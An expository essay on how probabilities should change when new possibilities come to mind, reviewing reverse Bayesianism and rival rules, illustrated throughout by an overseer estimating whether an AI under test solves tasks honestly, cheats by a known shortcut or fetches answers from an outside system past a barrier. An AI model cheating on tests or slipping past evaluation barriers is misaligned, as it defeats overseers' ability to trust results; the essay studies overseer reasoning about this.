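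In the extended theory, probabilities keep their ratios only among the old states that remain possible. Suppose that while tracing the outside route, the overseer finds that somebody had already closed the known shortcut in this version of the test. The shortcut's probability falls to 0, while the intended solution and failure keep their ratio of 5 : 3. If the overseer assigns 0.05 to the outside system, the intended solution gets about 0.594 and failure about 0.356.

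Oddly, this lets the overseer cut the shortcut's probability from 0.04 to zero in the course of the discovery, but not to 0.02 while keeping the other probabilities in proportion. Karni and colleagues defend this by arguing that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support one, never prove it, so a person may reasonably keep the relative probabilities unless a hypothesis is falsified. But evidence against a hypothesis also comes in degrees. An overseer who finds that the shortcut has become harder to use should be able to lower its probability, but would have to do so in a separate step, by conditionalising.

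Updating in separate steps can lead to worse decisions if they are made between the steps. The athlete could add the new consequence first and remove the old state later, and he would end with the same probabilities. But if he had to decide in between, he might still take the drug, because he would still think it could get him ready in time.

### Do the arguments for conditionalisation carry over?

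Conditionalisation is intuitive, and philosophers have also argued that people who update in any other way can expect to make worse decisions or hold less accurate beliefs. Beliefs are more accurate when they give truths probabilities closer to 1 and falsehoods probabilities closer to 0. Pettigrew applies six of these arguments to awareness growth. They form three pairs, each with one argument about decisions or bets and one about accuracy, and both arguments in a pair give the same result.

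| What the arguments evaluate | Practical version | Accuracy version | Result for a refinement | Result for an expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected value of a plan for updating | Brown | Greaves and Wallace | No constraint | No constraint |
| Old and new probabilities taken together | Lewis | Briggs and Pettigrew | The old must be an average of the possible new ones | The same |
| The expected value of the new probabilities | A variant of Gallow's | Gallow | Keep the old probabilities | No constraint |

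Peter Brown argues that, judged by a person's prior, a plan to conditionalise has the highest expected utility. Calculating this expectation requires a prior that covers each thing the person might learn. The overseer's prior can cover "the next run fails", but not "I shall think of outside systems", because an overseer who had a probability for that would already have thought of them. The expected value is therefore undefined, and the argument yields no constraint. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's version, about accuracy, fails for the same reason. One might calculate the expectation on the overseer's behalf, using a fuller set of probabilities that agrees with the prior wherever the prior assigns one. The argument would then require the overseer to keep every old probability. Pettigrew replies that this begs the question, because the dispute is over whether the prior should still be used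 to judge plans.

David Lewis's argument does better because it still holds when awareness grows, but it rules out very little. It shows that if a person's prior is not a weighted average of the probabilities they might end up with, somebody can offer them bets, some now and some later, that are certain to lose them money. Suppose the overseer's probability for an intended solution falls from 0.60 to 0.10 after the discovery, for no good reason. The overseer still satisfies the requirement if they would have gone to 0.70 after some other discovery, because 0.60 is the average of 0.10 and 0.70 with weights of one sixth and five sixths. Someone can always invent a balancing response like this afterwards.

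Dmitri Gallow's argument, which involves no planning, selects the new probabilities with the highest expected accuracy, calculated from the prior over only the possibilities that the evidence has left open. A refinement rules nothing out, so the prior itself has the highest expected accuracy and the old outcomes keep their probabilities. That agrees with reverse Bayesianism, but Pettigrew thinks it too strict, because in some cases a discovery splits the old possibilities unevenly and a reasonable person would change the odds between them. In an expansion, the prior covers only part of what might happen, so it can't be used to calculate expected accuracy.

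The overseer's discovery is an expansion, so none of the six arguments gives a reason to keep the old odds. A defender of the rule could reply that the overseer can still use the prior to evaluate runs that end in one of the three old ways. Gallow's reasoning, applied to those runs alone, supports keeping the old probabilities conditional on V, which is Bradley's principle. But the reply works only if the overseer still trusts the prior about those runs.

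Trust of this kind is central to Pettigrew's account. He argues that people have to reason from their prior only as long as they still see the world through it, and that awareness growth can make them stop seeing it that way more easily than new evidence can. Awareness growth usually undermines only part of the prior. Someone who thinks of a new political position that a friend might hold will reconsider the friend's politics, but not the number of white rhinos left in the wild. The parts a person stops trusting are typically those they would have set differently had they known of the new possibility from the start.

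An overseer can use that by asking whether they would have assigned 0.60 to an intended solution if outside systems had been on the list from the start. They probably wouldn't have if they got the figure by counting correct answers that nobody had traced. Pettigrew offers this as a description of when people abandon their priors, and denies that any norm governs when they should. A body that has to justify its risk estimates to others will want a firmer basis for deciding when to abandon its priors.

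Another betting argument does count against giving the new outcome zero probability. Suppose the overseer bets on the three old outcomes, paying 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, for a total of 1. Each bet returns 1 if its outcome occurs. They break even if the run ends in any of the old ways and lose everything if it uses the outside system, so they can lose but cannot gain. Pettigrew considers this less compelling than an argument from certain loss. It also shows only that δ should be above zero.

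### Experiments on people

Economists have tested both the rule and an assumption behind it. Karni and Vierø originally assumed that people who become aware of something new keep the same attitude to risk, and so rank lotteries over familiar prizes as they did before. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that this already follows from the other axioms, so if attitudes to risk did shift, at least one of those axioms would not describe people accurately. Ma and Schipper tested the assumption in 2017 and could not reject it. Schipper notes that their participants became aware only of additional outcomes in some lotteries, and of nothing that might change their outlook. Araujo and Piermont returned to the subject in *Unawareness and risk taking* (2023), which concerns the role of context.

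Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested the rule itself. In their first experiment, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. Without knowing these numbers, the students estimated the share of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn, emptied its 15 balls into the first and asked again. The new balls were worth 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others.

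The experimenters told some groups that the urn contained "two and only two prizes", and the surprise did not affect the payment those groups already had at stake. It affected that payment only for groups who had been told that new balls might be added. The experimenters used this design because an unannounced surprise that affected the payment already at stake would have required deceiving people.

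On average, the students behaved as the rule requires. Their estimates for the two old prizes fell by roughly 0.10 and 0.12, while the average change in the ratio between them was at most 0.04 in any group. Becker and colleagues found no systematic bias in three of the four groups. In the fourth, which had been warned and then saw the high prize, 61 of 100 students moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other. Across all groups, only 68 of 343 students kept exactly the same ratio, and most of the others moved it a little up or down, so the lack of systematic bias doesn't show that individuals follow the rule.

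The students could also leave some probability for prizes they had not seen, but hardly any did, so overseers whose listed outcomes add up to 1 seem to be doing something common. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students gave estimates that added up to exactly 1, including 182 of the 193 who had been warned that new balls might come. After the surprise, the number who left some probability unassigned rose from 10 to 44.

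In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew marbles one at a time from virtual urns containing up to four colours. After each draw they estimated the share of every colour seen so far and of anything else. Again the ratios did not shift significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. This evidence is weaker, because many of those who kept a ratio constant had not changed any estimate, possibly because a button let them fill in their previous answers.

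When a new colour appeared, students gave that colour and the remaining unknowns a higher combined probability than they had given all the unknowns before. Becker and colleagues see this as a known bias in which people give a possibility more weight once somebody has spelled it out. Some increase might be reasonable, though, since drawing an unseen colour is evidence that the urn held more unseen colours than the students had thought.

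None of this can establish that an overseer ought to keep the old odds. People regularly violate conditionalisation in experiments, and few theorists take that as a reason to give it up. Such tests can show that people are able to follow a rule, and which mistakes they tend to make when they apply it. The students' answers were right because of how the urn worked. As Becker and colleagues (2020) point out in the working paper of the same title, the old balls stay in the urn, so their proportions relative to one another hold however many new ones arrive.

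The overseer has no such guarantee. The outside route may have been open all along, and some of the runs behind the 0.60 may have used it. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024) found that participants kept to the old ratios when the new world contained elements of the old one, but eventually gave up their model for a completely different one when the old regime itself might have been replaced.

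## When a discovery should change the old odds

An overseer who learns that the system can fetch answers from outside has a reason to doubt some of its apparent successes, but no similar reason to doubt its failures. Suppose the overseer now thinks that one in four of the runs they would have counted as intended solutions actually fetched the answer. The probability of a fetched answer is then 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, and the probability of an intended solution falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Failure and the known shortcut stay at 0.36 and 0.04. An intended solution was 1.67 times as likely as a failure and is now 1.25 times as likely.

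Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities, appears to forbid this revision. Its critics think such revisions are often rational. Its defenders mostly reply that the critics have misdescribed the cases, so the two sides might still give the overseer the same probabilities.

### New possibilities that bear on old ones

Steele and Stefánsson offer three counterexamples to the rule. In one, nineteenth-century physicists had never thought of special relativity, but they could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. After Einstein introduced the theory and they accepted it, their confidence that the speed doesn't depend on the observer's motion rose relative to their confidence that it does.

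In the second example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to the possibility that they are just good friends.

To see why, suppose, with made-up numbers, that before that evening you gave an affair a probability of 0.05 and friendship 0.95. You thought a secret visit had a chance of 0.5 if they were having an affair, but only 0.005 if they were friends, because you could think of no innocent reason for it. Seeing the visit then raises the probability of an affair to 0.84. If the thought of a party raises the chance of a secret visit between friends to 0.05, the same calculation gives an affair a probability of only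 0.34, even though you have seen nothing new.

The third example builds on the cinema refinement, in which you realize that the film's dialogue might be easy or hard to follow. You know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy dialogue. You also associate easy dialogue with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

In all three examples, the person treats the new possibility as evidence about which of the old ones is true. A defender might object that the filmgoer had merely reasoned carelessly, since they knew about the owner all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer lacked a necessary link, the idea that language is one of the ways a film can be difficult. In their book, they add that if a discovery does show someone that their earlier beliefs were flawed, it is hard to see why that person should have to keep the ratios in those beliefs.

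The two expansion examples are weaker objections to the rule in the form that Karni and Vierø proved. Their rule covers fully specific states, each of which excludes all the others, including the new ones. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible for such states. "They are just good friends" is not such a state, because people can be just good friends and also be planning a party.

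The overseer's category "correct answer" is equally broad. If the outside system gets a probability of 0.15 and the three old outcomes keep their ratios, they fall to 0.51, 0.306 and 0.034. Assuming that runs using the outside system end in a correct answer, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.64 to 0.694. The ratio of correct answers to failures rises from 1.78 to 2.27, even though the odds between the old outcomes are unchanged.

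The overseer's drop from 0.60 to 0.45 is a more serious challenge. A run that uses the outside system is neither an intended solution nor a failure, yet the odds between those two outcomes still change.

### Which old outcome gives way

Mahtani (2020) raises a separate objection in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describing two cases that have the same formal structure but call for different responses.

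Suppose you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give each of them a probability of 0.5. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you keep the odds between the landlord and a tenant, both stay at 0.5, because one or the other must be singing. If you also keep the odds between the landlord and Bob, Bob stays at 0.5 and nothing is left for the other tenant. It is more sensible to keep the landlord and Bob equal and lower both, which might give 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant.

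In the second case, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and tails 0.5 each, so the lion also gets 0.5. You then discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The starting probabilities follow the same pattern as in the flat, but here heads must stay at 0.5 because the coin is fair. Stonehenge's probability has to come from the lion's alone, perhaps leaving heads at 0.5, the lion at 0.4 and Stonehenge at 0.1.

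Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule is likely to give the right answer in both cases. The two cases differ only in what the person knows about flats and coins, which the probabilities don't reflect.

The overseer faces the same choice. The table gives the outside system 0.15 in every revision and assumes that runs using it end in a correct answer.

| | Before | Taken from all three in proportion | Taken from intended solutions | Taken from failures |
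|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the test as intended | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Fails | 0.36 | 0.306 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Cheats by the known shortcut | 0.04 | 0.034 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Takes the answer from an outside system | no entry | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ratio of intended solutions to failures | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 2.86 |
| All correct answers | 0.64 | 0.694 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

If the route has always been open and nobody has changed the system or the machines, learning how some correct answers came about is no reason to expect more of them. The total probability of a correct answer should stay at 0.64, so the new outcome should take its probability from the intended solutions, as Stonehenge does from the lion. If the route opened only yesterday and the system uses it only when it would otherwise fail, the probability should come from failures, which shifts the old odds toward the intended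 solutions instead of away from them. Scaling all three outcomes down in proportion would be appropriate if the route were newly opened and whether the system took it didn't depend on how the run would otherwise have ended.

Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Two guests might both hear, without warning, that the singer is another tenant. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who has often stayed in the cosy flat would be astonished. It is hard to explain this difference if neither guest had any prior attitude towards there being another tenant. On one version of Mahtani's view, both guests already assigned a probability to there being another tenant, and where new evidence prompts the thought, ordinary conditionalisation accounts for the change.

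Mahtani only sketches this account, and it would be hard to use in an investigation because nobody can reliably establish afterwards what an overseer would have bet on a possibility they had never considered. The investigator can usually find out how the overseer labelled the runs and when the route opened, which is enough to choose between the columns in the table.

### Whether the old outcome is still the same one

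A defender of the rule can argue that the critics use one name for two different outcomes. Before the discovery, the overseer counted a run as solved whenever it ended in a correct answer without the known shortcut. That outcome still has its original probability of 0.60, because it now covers unaided solutions at 0.45 and answers from the outside system at 0.15, and its ratio to failure is still 5:3. "Solves the test as intended", in the stricter sense the overseer now needs, is a new outcome with no earlier probability to preserve, so on this reading the rule permits the revision it seemed to forbid.

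Steele and Stefánsson consider this defence ad hoc and think it makes the rule much less appealing. They argue that if the aim is to describe how things look to the person revising their beliefs, it is more natural to treat the physicists' question about light as the same question before and after Einstein. Mahtani warns that if every growth in awareness creates a new set of propositions, the rule loses all content.

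These replies work against someone who redefines the outcomes only after seeing which odds have changed. They are weaker when an earlier record defines the outcomes. If the test plan said that a run counts as solved when the answer matches and the shortcut has left no trace, then the 0.60 referred to that definition, and the overseer can show this without appealing to the discovery.

Roussos turns this idea into a procedure. In the first stage, you revise the set of possibilities, which includes deciding which old propositions correspond to which new ones. Roussos reformulates reverse Bayesianism to take this matching as an input, which lets it handle cases like Mahtani's. In the coin case, you could match the old 0.5 to tails rather than to the lion. In the flat case, you could match it to Bob rather than to "a tenant".

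Roussos leaves the choice of matching to the person but recommends a conservative one that preserves any earlier reasoning about the possibilities that the discovery hasn't disturbed. Roussos describes this as a partial proposal and spells it out only for a special case. It rightly leaves the overseer with the difficult judgement, which is deciding what the 0.60 referred to. After that, the ratio rule adds little more than arithmetic.

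De Canson's view that awareness grows only by refinement would settle part of the dispute, because it implies that old propositions always survive. In orthodox Bayesianism, as de Canson defines it, anyone who has a probability for a statement also has one for its negation, so the person with the wrapped book already had a probability for "neither a novel nor poems". Thinking of short stories splits only that possibility and leaves the proposition "novel" unchanged.

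Many philosophers rejected this approach because they saw no principled way to assign a probability to "something else" when nobody can say what it contains. De Canson replies that a person can know a good deal about it without knowing its content. If the friend who wrapped the book loves experimental literature, it is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems. Physicists know that their predecessors abandoned many theories, so they have reason to expect that a theory nobody has formulated will replace the current ones. Some explicit hypotheses are also just as hard to assign a probability to.

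This is a good defence of the catch-all, but it does not show that the old odds should be kept. The cinema example is a refinement, so it remains a counterexample even if all awareness growth is refinement. De Canson claims only that the view helps to formulate reverse Bayesianism properly, not that the rule is correct.

The view also doesn't determine what the overseer should believe now. Splitting a reserve of 0.02 could give the outside system at most 0.02, and getting to 0.15 would take evidence or a change of mind. Some people have no reserve because they are convinced that their list is complete. For their case, de Canson points to an older difficulty with orthodox Bayesianism, which requires people to recognise every necessary truth and to know which statements exclude one another. That explains what went wrong, but it doesn't give them new probabilities.

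### Awareness first, learning second

Another defence divides the discovery into two events. The overseer first becomes aware of the outside system and keeps the old odds, which gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.306, 0.034 and 0.15. They then learn something in the ordinary way, which changes the odds. To lower the ratio of intended solutions to failures from 1.67 to 1.25, they need evidence that is three quarters as likely if the next run is an intended solution as if it fails. On this view the rule governs only the first event, so a change in the odds can't refute it if the second event explains the change.

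Steele and Stefánsson reply that often nothing happens that could count as the second event. The friend who mentions a surprise party reports no new fact. They call the supposed second stage "an odd, spontaneous learning event" that would be hard to justify. Mahtani adds that if the new possibility starts with probability zero, conditionalisation can never raise it. That objection applies only to a version in which the first step assigns the new possibility zero, and the overseer's first step assigns it 0.15.

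The defence is more convincing than these replies suggest, because becoming aware of a possibility can itself be informative. Piermont describes a card player who thinks his opponent's moves make no sense under the rules and concludes that she is irrational. The player then discovers that the game has two variants. He learns nothing about the rules of either, but he now thinks she is much more likely to be playing sensibly by the rules she has in mind. More generally, anyone who becomes aware of a possibility also learns that they had been unaware of it.

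An overseer who has watched a run fetch its answer has also gained ordinary evidence. But if a colleague merely asks whether the system could fetch answers, the overseer may realise at once that nobody ever checked where the correct answers came from. The overseer already knew this and now draws a different conclusion from it, so calling this "learning" stretches the word. Mahtani points out that the problem is not special to awareness. A philosopher may think about three propositions for a long time, suddenly see how they are related and change her confidence in one of them, without any new evidence or idea. Strict Bayesians have to call her irrational, and those willing to do so can say the same of the overseer.

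### Two weaker rules

If the ratio rule is too strong, a weaker one might still constrain the overseer. Steele and Stefánsson formulate a principle called awareness rigidity, which is essentially Bradley's rule of holding the old probabilities fixed on the condition that one of the old possibilities is true. For every old proposition A:

P⁺(A | T*) = P(A)

Here T* describes how things stood before the discovery. More exactly, of the propositions that used to cover every possibility, it is the one that covers the fewest new possibilities. For the physicists, T* is "Newton's theory is true". They may change their odds on the two hypotheses about light, as long as their odds assuming Newton was right stay the same. So the principle can handle the relativity example, while the ratio rule can't.

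The principle fails in other cases. When a refinement splits every old possibility, T* covers everything, so the principle again requires the filmgoer to keep the old probabilities of a thriller and a comedy. It also fails for the coin, where T* is "heads or a lion". The principle would keep the lion's probability given T* at 0.5, but if Stonehenge has a probability of 0.1, the correct figure is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44.

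The overseer's revision also violates awareness rigidity. Given that the run ends in one of the three old ways, the probability of an intended solution is now 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53, but the principle requires 0.60. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether anyone can rationally violate the principle in an expansion. The overseer seems to be doing that, unless the 0.60 already covered answers from outside, in which case the discovery was a refinement.

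Steele and Stefánsson also describe when the old odds between two propositions should stay the same. Awareness rigidity must hold for both propositions, and the discovery must be evidentially irrelevant to the choice between them. It is irrelevant if the new possibilities exclude both propositions, or if the odds between them given the new possibilities equal the old odds. They concede that the conclusion follows from these conditions by logic alone, so the result gives no independent guidance on what to believe.

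It does expose the easy mistake of relying on evidential irrelevance alone. An earlier draft of their work did this, and Mahtani's coin showed that it was not enough. The outside system excludes both intended solutions and failures, so by their definition the discovery is irrelevant to the choice between the two. An overseer who checked only for overlap would keep the odds at 5:3 and miss the problem.

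Piermont takes a different approach with a rule called extended Bayesianism, which separates the effect of new awareness from the effect of the information that comes with it. Suppose a person becomes able to make finer distinctions and also learns E, which they might not have been able to express before. The rule requires that there be some intermediate set of probabilities, P̄, over the finer possibilities such that:

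1. P̄(A) = P(A) for every event A that the person could already describe.
2. P⁺(B) = P̄(B & E) / P̄(E) for every event B, old or new.

The second condition applies unless the old probabilities had already ruled E out. Piermont's patient, for example, gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. He then learns that C has two variants and that his tests exclude the second. If he splits C equally, he gives each variant 1/8, removes the second and rescales the rest, so A gets 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, but it has gone from twice as likely as C to four times as likely.

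The overseer can do the same with "counted as solved", their old label for a correct answer reached without the known shortcut. Suppose they become aware of the outside system and then, before they know the result of one run, read a log showing that the run did not use it.

| | Before | After becoming aware | After reading the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as solved | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| – solved unaided | no entry | 0.45 | 0.53 |
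| – answer from an outside system | no entry | 0.15 | 0 |
| Fails | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Cheats by the known shortcut | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The log rules out part of "counted as solved" and no part of the other two outcomes. Failure therefore stays nine times as likely as the known shortcut, while the ratio of "counted as solved" to failure drops from 1.67 to 1.25. Under the rule, the odds between two old events can change only if the information rules out part of at least one of them. If it rules out part of only one, the odds can't shift in favour of that event. An overseer who changes the odds must therefore be able to say what the discovery has excluded. For refinements, reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the discovery excludes nothing.

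Piermont extends the rule to expansions by applying it only to probabilities conditional on the old possibilities. The extended rule allows the overseer's 0.45, provided the discovery has ruled out part of what they had counted as an intended solution.

Extended Bayesianism does not determine whether the overseer should split 0.60 into 0.45 and 0.15 or into 0.59 and 0.01. It also sets almost no limits on updating when the evidence does not fully contain any of the old outcomes. Suppose the overseer learns from the log only that the system contacted an outside machine for some purpose, which could happen in a solved run, a failed run or a run that used the shortcut. The rule then permits any new probabilities, as long as old outcomes with probability zero stay at zero. Piermont accepts this result, arguing that such evidence amounts to a paradigm shift and can change how a person sees everything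 they had considered before.

### How much of the disagreement is about belief

In the overseer's case, most of the disagreement is about how to describe the revision. A defender who applies the 0.60 to "counted as solved" arrives at 0.45, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.15. A defender who adds a separate learning step can reach the same numbers, as can a critic who rejects the ratio rule altogether. All three would have the same expectations for the next test.

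Anyone who applies the ratio rule to "solves the test as intended" without asking what the label used to cover still reaches a different answer from the others. Suppose a log shows that a run did not use the outside system, and nobody knows the run's result yet. This person returns to a probability of 0.60 for an intended solution, the same as before the discovery, while the others arrive at 0.53. If a quarter of the runs counted as solved did fetch their answers, 0.53 is correct.

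The two sides also disagree about changes in belief that nobody can explain. Steele and Stefánsson think there is no general rule for conserving beliefs when awareness grows, because no clear boundary separates the beliefs a discovery affects from those it doesn't. If they are right, a reviewer has no general principle to cite against an overseer who cuts the probability of the intended solution from 0.60 to 0.10 without giving a reason.

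In *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) agrees that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions and that no exceptionless rule is likely to replace it, but denies that this leaves people without a systematic way to proceed. Even where reverse Bayesianism fails, it can still be part of a general procedure for revising probabilities.

That is probably the most useful position for an overseer who has to justify estimates to other people. They can keep the old odds by default and change them only if they can name a label that covered more than they thought, or evidence that favours one outcome over another. The drop from 0.60 to 0.45 is justified because nobody had traced the correct answers. Changing the nine-to-one odds between failure and the known shortcut would need a separate reason, such as evidence that the system is more inclined to cheat than the overseer had assumed.

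## When a surprise discredits the overseer's whole model

Keeping the old odds by default makes sense only while the overseer trusts the model that produced them. If an AI takes its answer from an outside system during a test, the problem may be only that one label was too broad. But the overseer may also have been wrong about the barriers around the test or how readily the AI cheats, which would put every estimate based on those beliefs in doubt. The economists Pietro Ortoleva and Burkhard Schipper have each proposed a rule for such cases. Under both rules, a person keeps several models in reserve and may switch from one to another.

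### Rejecting a model and choosing again

Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes a person who holds several priors, each with a weight for how credible it is, and a threshold ε between 0 and 1. The person proceeds as follows:

1. Before any news arrives, use only the prior with the greatest weight.
2. On learning A, look up the probability that this prior gave to A.
3. If that probability is above ε, keep the prior and conditionalise on A.
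4. If it is ε or less, return to the full set of priors, multiply each weight by the probability that the prior gave to A, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Choose the prior that now has the greatest weight, and conditionalise it on A.

The careful overseer who relied on a barrier expected the system to try for outside help in one run out of ten and the barrier to let through one attempt in a hundred. Suppose they also considered two less credible models, one in which the barrier lets through half of all attempts and another in which the system tries in every run. Now suppose that a run gets outside help.

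| Model | Weight before | Chance of outside help in a run | Weight × chance | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The barrier holds and the system seldom tries | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.26 |
| The barrier lets half of all attempts through | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0020 | 0.57 |
| The system tries in every run | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |

With a threshold ε of 0.01, the overseer rejects the first model and adopts the second, and their probability of outside help in the next run rises from 0.001 to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.0005, they keep the first model and the probability stays at 0.001. The choice of ε therefore matters a great deal, but the theory doesn't specify how to choose it, because ε describes how a particular person reacts to news.

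Ortoleva wanted to fix two weaknesses of conditionalisation. It does not define how to update after an event with probability zero, and it does not account for the experimental finding that people overreact to events they had thought possible but very unlikely. In Ortoleva (2010), the working paper of the same title, an investor relies on an economic model that assigns a very low probability to a financial crisis. When the crisis comes, she questions the model itself instead of updating within it.

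The rule follows from an axiom called Dynamic Coherence, which prevents circular changes in belief. Suppose hearing that the barrier failed would make an overseer certain that the system tried repeatedly. Hearing that the system tried repeatedly would make them certain that the logs show outside traffic, and hearing about the traffic would make them certain that the barrier failed. The axiom requires the overseer to end up with the same beliefs whichever of the three reports arrives. Ortoleva proves that people who satisfy it, along with some standard axioms, behave exactly as if they followed the five steps. If ε is zero, they conditionalise whenever they can and choose a new prior only after an event they had given zero probability.

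The probability of an event depends on how finely the overseer describes it. Under the three-outcome prior, ten runs that produce six intended solutions and four failures in one particular order have a probability of 0.6⁶ × 0.36⁴, or about 0.0008. Such a series is unsurprising, but its probability is below most plausible thresholds, so it would usually trigger a false alarm. This does little harm if the overseer selects the old prior again in step 5, because the result is then the same as ordinary conditionalisation.

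A more serious objection is that the person uses only one prior at a time. As Ortoleva acknowledges, a standard Bayesian would average the priors according to their weights. An overseer who does this starts with a probability of 0.0035 for outside help and moves to about 0.03 after the event, without needing a threshold. Ortoleva gives several reasons why people might still choose a single prior. Working out many models takes a lot of effort, people dislike being reminded that they don't know which one is right, and simple theories are less likely to overfit the data. Many overseers probably do rely on a single prior, since a test plan usually contains one account of how the test works.

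Switching models also exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that someone who rarely switches is exposed only to small ones. For example, before any outside run, the careful overseer would price a bet on a second one, conditional on a first, at 0.001. After the first, they would pay 0.05. A bookmaker can profit from the gap of 0.049 only if the first outside run happens, and the overseer gave that a probability of 0.001. The bookmaker can therefore guarantee the overseer a loss of only 0.049 × 0.001, or about 0.00005 for each unit at stake.

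The case for conditionalisation is also weaker when every model under consideration is wrong. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some other ways of updating can then do better. An overseer who has just encountered an unlisted option knows that their model was wrong in at least one respect. That is a reason to take alternatives to conditionalisation seriously, but not to prefer Ortoleva's in particular.

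Ortoleva shows that a person's choices reveal a reserve model only after the event that brings it into use, and even then several sets of models and weights would explain the same choices. Someone reviewing the overseer's work therefore can't tell whether the overseer had the leaky-barrier model in reserve or made it up afterwards. The overseer can settle this by writing down the alternatives and their weights before testing starts.

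### When a new idea is enough

Ortoleva's rule requires at least one of the priors to have given the event some probability. It therefore can't help the overseer who considered only three outcomes, because none of her priors included outside systems. Schipper extends the rule to such cases. The extended rule applies once the person realises that the event might occur, even if it hasn't. It doesn't use the threshold ε, because no old prior gave the event a probability to compare with it.

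Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the new probabilities, so each old prior has many possible successors that satisfy the rule. Schipper has the person divide each old prior's weight among its successors, then choose the single successor with the greatest weight.

Suppose that on a harder test, the overseer gives a weight of 0.9 to a leading prior of (1/2, 1/2), under which correct and wrong answers are equally likely. A rival prior of (2/3, 1/3), under which a correct answer is twice as likely as a wrong one, has a weight of 0.1. A colleague then asks whether a run might go outside the test. There are now four possibilities, because a correct or wrong answer may come from a run that stays inside the test or one that goes outside it. The overseer considers ten successors to the leading prior, in which the share of runs that go outside is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, but only one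 successor to the rival.

| Successor | Correct, inside | Correct, outside | Wrong, inside | Wrong, outside | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, every run goes outside | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.09 |
| Even odds, one run in two goes outside | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.09 |
| Seven more with even odds | … | … | … | … | 0.09 each |
| Even odds, one run in ten goes outside | 9/20 | 1/20 | 9/20 | 1/20 | 0.09 |
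| Two-to-one odds, one run in three goes outside | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The rival's successor now has the largest weight, 0.10 against 0.09, so the overseer's probability of a correct answer rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the colleague reported no fact about the system. The overseer applied the rule of keeping the old odds to every prior. They also applied it to the weights, since the successors with even odds still have a total weight of 0.9. To an observer, however, the overseer seems to have broken the rule. This can still happen when the overseer has greater confidence in the leading prior. If a weight of 0.99 is divided equally among a hundred successors, each gets 0.0099, which is less than the rival's 0.01.

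An averaging overseer would assign a correct answer a probability of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after the colleague's question. After the question, they would also assign a probability of about 0.30 to a run going outside, but that figure comes entirely from how they divided the weights. The jump to 2/3 therefore comes from the selection rule, and it also depends on how many successors the overseer happens to list. With eight successors to the leading prior instead of ten, each would have had a weight of 0.1125 and one of them would have been selected.

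Schipper accepts that the example can be read as either a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or a generalisation of it, and that choosing the likeliest prior makes the procedure somewhat non-Bayesian. The motivation is sound, since it isn't clear why someone should keep their old odds after finding that the list behind them was incomplete. Schipper thinks the old odds are safest to keep when the new idea doesn't transform how the person sees the subject. But the model doesn't represent a loss of trust. The leading prior keeps its total weight of 0.9 throughout, and it loses its lead only because its successors split that weight. An overseer who realises that nobody ever checked where the answers came from has a reason to lower the 0.9 itself, which would change the results of both averaging the priors and choosing the likeliest one.

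A threshold is most useful to an overseer as an alarm. When something happens that the working model made very unlikely, the overseer has good reason to stop and look for other models. Averaging the models' estimates then makes better use of the available information than relying on the best-supported model alone, provided the overseer also reports each model's estimate separately. An average of 0.03 for the probability of outside help doesn't show that one model gives 0.05 and another 0.001, or that checking the barrier could probably distinguish between them.

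### A run of surprises in one direction

An overseer who raises a risk estimate after each of three discoveries may wonder whether the first estimate was too low from the start. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains that a good Bayesian can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision, though many people believe otherwise. Someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, should expect to become more confident. Only the average change, weighted by probability, has to be zero, and it is zero here because a 99 per cent chance of rising one percentage point balances a 1 per cent chance of falling 99.

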